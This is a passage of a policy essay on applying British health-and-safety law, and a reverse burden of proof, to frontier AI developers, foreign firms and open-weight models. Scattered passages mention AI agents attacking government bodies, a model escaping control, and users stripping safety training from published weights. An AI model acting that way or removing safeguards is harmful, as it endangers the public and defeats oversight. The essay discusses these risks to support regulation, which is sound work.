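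Other parts of the British state have taken different positions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argued that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, and that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent harm. This supports putting the duty on developers, whoever has the burden of proof. The government has been less keen on controls during development. In April, the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked about requiring independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. His answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, which leaves room for an exception for frontier models.

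OpenAI's plan would require developers to hand over evidence, but not to persuade anyone that a model is safe. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, would evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan thinks the other obligations would have consequences only if developers were liable for severe harm, and the plan covers liability in a single principle. Most of the pressure on developers would therefore still come after harm had occurred.

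The power Amodei proposes is much stronger and applies earlier. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. The earlier start matters because the Claude break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, and one of them involved an internal research model that a rule applying only at release would not have covered.

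It is less clear who would have the burden of proof. As Stanton quotes the plan, the government could block models "if they present an unacceptable risk to the public", after a well-defined administrative process. This most naturally means that officials would have to find the risk unacceptable, and that a model would go ahead if they could not decide. Offshore, by contrast, a regulator that cannot decide does not give permission. A company can support mandatory testing and a government veto without accepting the burden of proof. A legislature that wants developers to have that burden would need to say so.

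None of the American proposals is law. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, say AI regulation will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate.

### Whether the demand amounts to a ban

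Critics of requiring proof of safety before release argue that nobody can prove an AI model safe, so the requirement would amount to a ban on frontier AI. They are right if proof means certainty. Amodei thinks it is possible to build AI safely, but he also says that nobody can reduce its risks to zero.

They are also right if the developer has to prove a very low risk from experience alone. If the law required it to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a catastrophe was below 1 in 10,000 a year, it would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, by the 3/*n* rule for tests with no failures.

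But a law can require proof of adequate precautions instead. COMAH operators must show which accidents could happen, what they have done about each, and why they have not done more, but they need not prove that their plants cannot explode. An AI developer could similarly document its tests and safeguards and explain why it rejected other precautions, probably within months. Some models would fail, but the rule would not ban all releases.

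Feakins and colleagues offer a similar answer for the worst cases. They note that if a model could end humanity, the harm seems infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would make the total risk infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer may go ahead once further reductions in risk would be grossly disproportionate. ALARP helps only if the law also sets a maximum value for the harm, as it would have to for section 40.

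A developer might also adopt every known safeguard and still have a very dangerous model, so the law would need a separate limit on the remaining risk, as it would alongside section 40. That limit would ban the model until safeguards improved, which seems hard to object to. Even Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

The number of models the law held back would depend largely on how it treated unclear evidence. Suppose developers submit 20 models in a year. The evidence clearly supports releasing 12, clearly shows that one is dangerous, and leaves seven in doubt. Developers can release 12 models if they have to persuade the regulator, but 19 if the regulator has to prove danger.

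Suppose also that one of the doubtful seven really is dangerous, and that another two months of work would find the fault and remove it. At £200 million for each model, the delay costs £1.4 billion, nearly all of it for models that were harmless. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, valued at £2 million each as before, the delay is worth its cost only if the dangerous model has at least a 1 in 14 chance of causing it. If it would kill ten million people, a chance of 1 in 14,000 is enough. (Both figures leave out any benefits to the public that the delay postpones.)

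The case for making developers persuade the regulator that a model is safe before release is strong for pandemics and fairly weak for ordinary harms. A law that demanded proof about everything a model might do wrong, from offensive language to poor legal advice, would hold back a lot of useful software for very little extra safety. It would also make the evidence about catastrophic harm harder to find among all the other evidence developers had to submit.

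### Paperwork without safety

A developer can produce the required documents without making its model any safer. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the Nimrod had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

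The document may also fail to reach decision-makers. Rushton and Finch describe a COMAH safety report whose circulation list included only the company's safety manager and the control room. They ask how the company's leaders could have known what it contained and agreed to it. At a frontier developer, the equivalent would be a safety case that the safety team wrote and the executives who set the release date never read.

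Some AI safety researchers think the method encourages this. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt's fear that safety cases would damage developers' thinking. He would rather developers concentrated on gathering evidence. His worry is reasonable, because an engineer whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. That describes good practice, but a developer in a hurry to release a model has a strong incentive to do it badly.

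One possible remedy is a "risk case", in which somebody argues that the system is dangerous. In an influential 2024 paper, Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested that reviewers read one alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical because the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. The idea may still deserve a trial for AI, because a reviewer who knows less than the developer would benefit if an informed opponent pointed out the weaknesses.

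The yearly independent audit in OpenAI's blueprint would check the company only against its own framework, so it might not solve the problem. Khan notes that the company would also decide what to leave out of its public reports to protect security and trade secrets, and recommends that the company file a full, confidential version with a regulator, who could check whether the omissions were justified.

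A reverse burden at trial gives the developer another reason to take its safety case seriously, because its lawyers will not want to rely on one that its own engineers would contradict under cross-examination.

### A regulator that knows less than the developer

The regulator also has to be able to tell a good safety case from a bad one. The US government has classified intelligence and weapons experts, but Khan points out that it lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' skilled staff. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it would be testing. That might be the quickest way to fill the gap, but it would give the companies considerable influence over what counts as passing.

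Some dangers have no accepted test. Khan gives loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI) as examples. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined. Such details can take years to settle. Four years after the US passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies had to report.

Britain is better placed in one respect, because AISI has tested frontier models since 2023. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stresses that AISI is not a regulator and its work has depended partly on attracting talented staff.

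A shortage of staff at the regulator would have opposite effects under the two kinds of rule. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and a proper assessment takes a team six weeks. Two teams could assess about 17 of the 30 models. Under a rule like OpenAI's, developers could release the other 13 without a finished assessment once the deadline passed. Under the offshore rule, those models would have to wait, and the queue would grow by 13 a year. The offshore rule would therefore give developers good reason to support a larger budget for the regulator, whereas under OpenAI's rule they would benefit from a slow regulator.

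Khan thinks a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers. Amodei would allow either, and also wants evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could see decisions as the developer made them, including training choices that a test at release cannot reveal. But they might come to share the assumptions of the people they work beside, so they should probably report to the regulator and move between companies.

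Even a well-staffed regulator will sometimes accept a bad safety case. If the model then causes a catastrophe, the developer will tell the jury that the government's own experts saw its evidence and agreed. That argument is fair if the developer disclosed everything, but poor if the regulator relied on tests the developer chose and ran. An AI law should therefore treat the regulator's acceptance as evidence for the defence, but not as a complete answer to the charge.

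## Foreign developers and published model weights

A British regulator can refuse permission only to a company that needs it. Firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced AI models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes these firms as outside the UK's jurisdiction, which is broadly right about where they are but too simple as a statement of law. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, so British law may reach some of what these companies do even if it cannot reach all of it.

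### A model trained in California and used in Leeds

The 1974 Act applies in England, Wales and Scotland. The government can extend it elsewhere by order, and the official notes to the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* list several such orders. The main current one, from 2013, covers offshore oil and gas installations, pipelines, offshore wind farms and certain other work in British waters. It does not mention computers in other countries.

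Suppose a company trains a model in California, and an engineering firm in Leeds uses it over the internet. The model's advice exposes people in Leeds to serious danger. A prosecutor would argue that the section 3 offence is exposing people to risk, and that these people are in Leeds. English courts will generally try a crime if a substantial part of it took place in England. In *R v Sheppard* (2010), the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men for publishing racially inflammatory material on a website hosted in California. The server's location did not matter because the men had produced and controlled the material in England.

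The facts about the model are nearly the reverse, because the people in control are in California and only the danger is in England. The developer would also argue that section 3 concerns how an employer conducts its business, most of which it does in America. It could add that Parliament would have had little reason to create a power to extend the Act abroad if the Act already applied there. The prosecutor's best reply is that orders made under that power protect people working at sea and do not concern a danger that reaches Leeds from abroad.

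The outcome would probably depend on what the developer does in Britain. If it runs the model in a British data centre, or its own staff sell access from London, a court could find that it conducts part of its business in Britain. It would then have to take all reasonably practicable precautions in that part of the business, such as filtering British customers' requests. If the London office belongs to a separate subsidiary, the prosecutor might have to charge the subsidiary, which could refuse to sell an unsafe model but could not retrain it.

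Decisions about training are harder to reach. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a copyright case in which Getty Images alleged that Stability AI had copied its pictures to train an image generator. Although Stability AI is based in London, Getty accepted by the time of the trial that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and it dropped that claim.

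Copyright law also gives companies a reason to train elsewhere. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has said that it makes developing a frontier language model in Britain illegal. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that this overstated the law, and that the real obstacle is how difficult and expensive it is to license so much material. On either view, a safety duty limited to training in Britain would apply to very few frontier models.

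Some AI models could harm people in Britain without having any British customers. Breese cites reports that AI agents from American companies attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Companies also use unreleased models internally. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces a letter in which AISI told the Prime Minister that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. If an unreleased model escaped control in California, it could hurt people in Leeds.

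To cover these cases, a new duty would have to protect people in Great Britain from a developer's activities anywhere in the world. Parliament could do this with a few words. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for example, covers certain companies that provide services in the UK, wherever they are established, according to *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* by the law firm Travers Smith. A duty based on danger to people in Britain would go further, because it would apply even to companies that provide no services in the UK.

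### The importer's duty

Section 6 already addresses the problem of foreign manufacturers by holding the importer responsible. Subsection (7) limits the section's duties to things done in the course of a business or similar undertaking, and to matters within the person's control. Under that rule alone, an importer of a badly designed press could argue that it had no control over the design.

Subsection (8A) removes this excuse by keeping an importer responsible for what the foreign designer or manufacturer did, or had within its control. Subsection (8) relieves a supplier of some of its duty if the customer promises in writing to take specified steps to make the article safe, but under subsection (8A) such a promise does not relieve an importer of responsibility for the foreign maker's faults.

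The importer's duty is still to do what is reasonably practicable, so the foreign maker's carelessness does not automatically make the importer guilty. The importer could try to show that it had tested the press thoroughly, or that nobody sold a safer one. But section 40 would require the importer to prove this, and proving only that it had no control over the design would not be enough.

This is awkward to apply to AI even if a court accepts that software can be an "article". The Act does not define "import", and it was written for things that people set, clean and maintain. When the Leeds firm uses a model over the internet, the model stays on the developer's computers and only text crosses the border, so it is hard to say that anybody has imported the model.

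A British cloud company that copies the model onto its own servers and charges for access looks more like an importer. So does the Leeds firm if it downloads its own copy. A prosecutor could cite the Getty case, in which the trial judge accepted in 2025 that an "article" in copyright law could be intangible. But the 1974 Act has different wording and a different purpose, so a court might not read it the same way.

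If it did carry over, a large bank that used a foreign model over the internet would still not be an importer, but an engineering firm with 12 staff that downloaded one could be answerable for choices the model's developer made in Beijing. That would worsen the problem the Joint Committee on Human Rights described, in which liability passes from developers to businesses with fewer resources.

A new law could avoid this by defining the importer as the first business to offer a foreign model commercially in Britain. It could also make the foreign developer appoint a British representative, but would then have to require the representative to hold insurance or a deposit. Otherwise the developer could appoint a company with one employee and no money.

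### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. It also applies to foreign providers of AI systems if people use the systems' output in the EU. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the market. Developers who release their models under free and open-source licences are exempt from this requirement, unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

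Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution, a business that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider. This rule resembles the importer's duty in section 6, but it fits software better because it does not depend on a physical import.

The Leeds case would be much easier under a British version of these rules, since the developer's customers are in Britain. The rules would help less with a model that is never sold in Britain but endangers people there. For example, a terrorist in another country could use such a model to make a virus that reaches Britain.

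### Convicting a foreign company and making it pay

Extending the duty abroad would let a British court convict a foreign developer, but not necessarily enforce the sentence. The court could collect a fine from the company's British bank accounts and property, and perhaps from money that British customers owed it. Beyond that, the authorities would need another country's help, and American courts have traditionally refused to enforce foreign criminal fines.

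A prosecutor might have to seek extradition to try directors. The extradition treaty between the UK and the United States covers only conduct punishable in both countries by at least a year in prison. The section 3 offence carries a maximum of two years, which is long enough, but American law has no close equivalent. The prosecutor would probably need evidence of a more serious offence, such as manslaughter. Britain has no extradition treaty with mainland China, and Chinese law forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens.

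Access to British customers is a more practical form of pressure. Suppose a foreign developer makes $800 million a year in Britain, expects to do so for another ten years, and has $400 million of property here. If it refused to pay a fine and left, it would lose about $8.4 billion, so if a court fined it $20 billion, it would be better off leaving than paying.

This changes the earlier near-miss example, in which a $3 billion precaution was worth taking because it saved the developer $3.6 billion in expected fines. That calculation assumed the developer would pay the whole $20 billion fine. If it can leave Britain and lose only $8.4 billion, the expected saving under a reverse onus falls to about $1.5 billion, and it will not take the precaution. If several countries with a combined market three times Britain's acted together, leaving would cost about $25 billion. The developer would then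 pay the fine, and the precaution would be worth taking again.

Ministers have also sought a power over British buyers, which would not depend on foreign courts. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, describes amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill published in August. A senior minister could order companies in critical sectors, including energy, water, transport and health, to stop buying from a supplier or to remove equipment already installed. The proposal adapts powers the government used to restrict equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in 5G networks. The minister would have to act on national security grounds but would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order.

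Such a power could exclude a dangerous model much faster than a prosecution could. But it has little to do with who bears the burden of proof, because the supplier might never learn that there was an allegation to answer. A narrower power could let a court that had convicted a foreign developer in public bar it from the British market until it paid its fine.

### What British ministers have decided

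The government took steps towards regulating foreign developers in October 2026. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks, and promised to consider how the cyber bill could better protect essential services (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and impose sanctions if they refused. If an energy company used a foreign model, or a product built on one, the model's developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives a milder account,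 in which the amendment helps the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Consultation and secondary legislation would follow. Both accounts could be right, because ministers can be given wide powers that they intend to use sparingly.

The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even on Smith's broad reading, the AI clause is about supervision and cyber security. It would not create anything like section 40. A model that helped someone make a pathogen at home would be well outside the clause's main purpose.

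Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that common international principles should come before further national legislation. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November. It would cover human oversight, incident reporting, independent evaluation of risks and the direction of AI development towards beneficial uses. He accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit.

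In early December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before commercial release. Her recommendations included models that anyone can download. She compared AISI's £80 million with the more than £2 trillion the world spends on AI each year. The next day the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent testing, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports. He argued that Britain could do little to restrain development concentrated in the United States and China, and that by acting alone it could lose access to the technology it needs to defend itself.

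Smith cites research on access to models by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no general AI law, so such a law cannot explain the 7%. The difference of four percentage points is a better rough guide to the effect of the EU's stricter rules, although those include much besides the AI Act. That loss of access is real but fairly small. It might be larger under a criminal law with a reverse onus, since a company's lawyers could worry more about prison sentences than about paperwork requirements.

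Reynolds is right that a foreign developer can refuse to sell to Britain. His argument is strongest when a country acts alone against a danger that crosses borders, because Britain would lose the model's benefits and the virus could still reach it. His argument is weaker if developers can satisfy British law with work they already do for other governments. If Britain accepted the safety case a developer had prepared for the EU or California, and required only what was missing, the developer would have much less reason to leave.

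### Why publication changes the question

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers and alter it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that developers lose control once they publish. They can't suspend a dangerous customer, read the customer's logs or later add a better filter to the copies other people run, as they could if they had kept the weights private.

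So under section 40, a court would ask what was reasonably practicable before publication. The developer could not defend itself by saying that nothing more was possible afterwards, because it had chosen to make further precautions impossible. Section 6(7) limits the developer's duty to matters within its control, but that would not help it much, because it controlled the decision to publish even though it does not control the copies.

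The expected harm also depends on how long people use the model. Suppose a model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10,000 people. At £2 million a death, the expected harm is £2 million a year. A developer that hosts the model and retires it after a year must take account of that £2 million. If people use published copies for five years and the yearly risk stays the same, the expected harm is £10 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer might have to spend up to £100 million on precautions before publishing, compared with £20 million for the hosted model. The yearly risk might instead fall as better models replaced this one, or rise as people built better tools around it.

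Developers who expect the standard for safeguards to rise have a reason to publish a model's weights before it does. A company that hosts a model has to keep up as safeguards improve, but one that publishes the weights can argue that a jury must judge it by the standards of the day it published. To counter this incentive, the law could require developers to allow for likely improvements before an irreversible release. For example, a developer might have to host the model for six months first and publish the weights only if nothing serious went wrong.

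The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" as one of the ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and wants stronger safeguards. The committee is right to describe the problem in terms of irreversibility. A hosted model may be able to do as much as an open-weight model, or more, but releasing weights carries the added danger that nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

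### Whether safeguards survive alteration

Many safeguards can be removed once a model's weights are published. The filters that check a hosted model's requests and answers are usually separate programs, so a person running their own copy can leave them out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the model itself, but Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often easily remove such safeguards.

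If one person strips a published model's safety training and posts the result, anyone can download it. Suppose 1,000 people have the skill to do this, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. It would therefore not help a developer to tell a jury that most users would leave the safeguard alone, because those users could download the altered copy.

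Removing dangerous material before training works better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions, filtered material related to biological threats out of training data. The resulting models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material much better than models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. They were also very small by 2026 standards, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

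This is useful evidence for a prosecutor. A developer that published a capable model in 2027 without filtering its biology data would have to explain why it had ignored a safeguard that researchers had described two years earlier. It might have a good answer if filtering would have ruined a model meant for medical research. Filtering would probably help less against hacking, because a model learns many of the relevant skills from ordinary programming data.

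A developer can also test how dangerous its model could become if someone retrained it to do harm. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the altered model was less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold, but slightly better at biology than existing open models. Another large developer would find it hard to claim that such a test is impracticable, because OpenAI has already done one.

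A developer can fairly argue that its release added little danger compared with existing open models. But if courts always accepted this argument, the danger could grow without anyone being responsible. If each new open model were 20% more dangerous than the last, the tenth would be about six times as dangerous as the model before the first, yet every developer could truthfully say that it had added only a little. A jury should therefore hear about existing models but not treat the comparison as decisive, and the law could set a fixed limit on the capabilities of any published model.

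### Who else could owe a duty

Other businesses control what happens after publication, and many are easier to reach than the developer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that governments should require developers, companies that run models, companies that offer them to customers, and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has an obvious interest in sharing the responsibility, but the principle is sound and close to that of section 6(7).

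A company that runs an open model for paying customers is the best candidate for a reverse burden. It sees their requests and can filter them or cut off a suspicious customer. If it has servers or staff in Britain, an inspector can serve a notice on it. A jury could reasonably expect it to replace any safeguards the developer had left out.

The operator of a website that only offers the weights for download can do less. It can remove a file or warn users about it, but it cannot see what users do with their copies. Section 6 might not cover the operator, because the Act defines "supply" as sale, lease, hire or hire-purchase, and these sites usually give the weights away. A developer that gives its weights away would still owe a duty as a designer. A new law could require sites to take down a model when a regulator showed that it was dangerous, though copies would remain elsewhere.

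Anyone who strips out a model's safeguards is responsible for the new danger this creates. Section 6 could treat a business that did this as the designer of the altered version. The duty would be harder to apply to a hobbyist at home, because it covers only things done in the course of a business or other undertaking. The EU's guidelines also have a gap. They generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training, and stripping out safeguards takes far less than that.

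Businesses that use open models in Britain already have duties. If a water company in Leeds let a downloaded model control its pumps, sections 3 and 40 would apply as they do to any other danger from its business, even if the model's developer was in China. This is probably the clearest way existing law applies to open-weight models. These sections would give the company a strong reason to test the model and limit what it could do, but they would have no effect on someone who downloaded the same model to plan an attack.

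### The benefits of open release

Open weights have advantages. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can examine how a model works without asking its developer for permission. A downloaded copy also keeps working if a foreign government or company cuts off access, so open weights partly address the loss of access that worries Reynolds.

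The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects the low cost and easy availability of Chinese open-weight models to speed up their adoption worldwide. It thinks AI systems developed abroad could become widely embedded in the British economy as a result.

Most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese, and Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer ones so that China does not dominate the field. This is a good reason not to ban open release entirely, because if only less careful developers publish models, everybody who wants an open model will use one of theirs.

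The reasonable practicability test would handle these benefits badly, because HSE's approach counts the costs to the duty-holder, and a developer that gives its model away may lose very little money by withholding it. Suppose withholding a model would cost its developer £5 million and the public £2 billion in lost benefits. The model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 10,000 people, so the expected harm is one death, valued at £2 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the law could require the developer to give up as much as £20 million. If a jury treated withholding as a precaution, the developer would have to withhold a model that did far more good than harm.

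If the law counted the £2 billion benefit to the public, the developer could publish. But if the catastrophe would kill ten million people, the expected harm would be £2 billion and the limit would be £20 billion, so the developer would have to withhold the model even after counting its benefits. A law on open release should probably count benefits to the public, because it would then permit most open models and prohibit the few that might contribute to a pandemic.

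A developer also has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It could publish a smaller model, or publish a version without the dangerous biology and give the full version only to vetted laboratories. It would struggle to prove that none of these was reasonably practicable.

A delay before publication can help too. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, as Hedlin reports. If that gap lasts, strict rules for closed models would keep a new hacking ability away from the public for only about that long. Defenders could still use the closed models during those months to find and fix weaknesses first. A biological danger would be harder to deal with in that time, since a vaccine takes longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

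### When the copies already exist

The hardest case for a reverse burden of proof is a foreign developer that has already published its weights. Suppose a Chinese company with no British office publishes a model's weights in March 2027 without having filtered the biology data used to train it. Within a week, somebody removes the model's safety training and posts the altered copy. In 2028 a man in Leeds runs that copy on his own computer to help make a virus, which kills 3,000 people.

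If Parliament had required developers anywhere to protect people in Britain, including from misuse of their models by others, the prosecutor might well succeed. Police could find the altered model on the man's computer, along with his conversations with it. The developer could argue that somebody else had removed the model's safeguards, but somebody was almost certain to do so. The developer would then have to prove that filtering the training data was not reasonably practicable, which would be difficult after *Deep Ignorance*. The reverse burden would work as intended if the company came to court, but it might not appear.

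The conviction would achieve very little. The company has no property in Britain to cover a fine, its directors are in China, and the copies would still be on thousands of computers. Barring the company from the British market would be a weak threat if it earned nothing there from a model it gave away.

British authorities would have had a better chance of limiting the damage in 2027. An inspector could have ordered British companies to stop running the model for customers, and a minister could have ordered water and energy companies to remove it. Those orders would have protected pumps and power stations, but the man in Leeds would have kept his copy. To stop him, the authorities would have needed measures outside AI law, such as checks by the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

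Only pressure on the developer before March 2027 could have kept the model itself from him. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For a model that has not yet been trained, the obvious chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips. The other possibility is a rule in the developer's own country. China and the United States are both in the G20, so the agreement Burnham wants could place a duty on developers in the countries where they train their models, if both governments accepted it.
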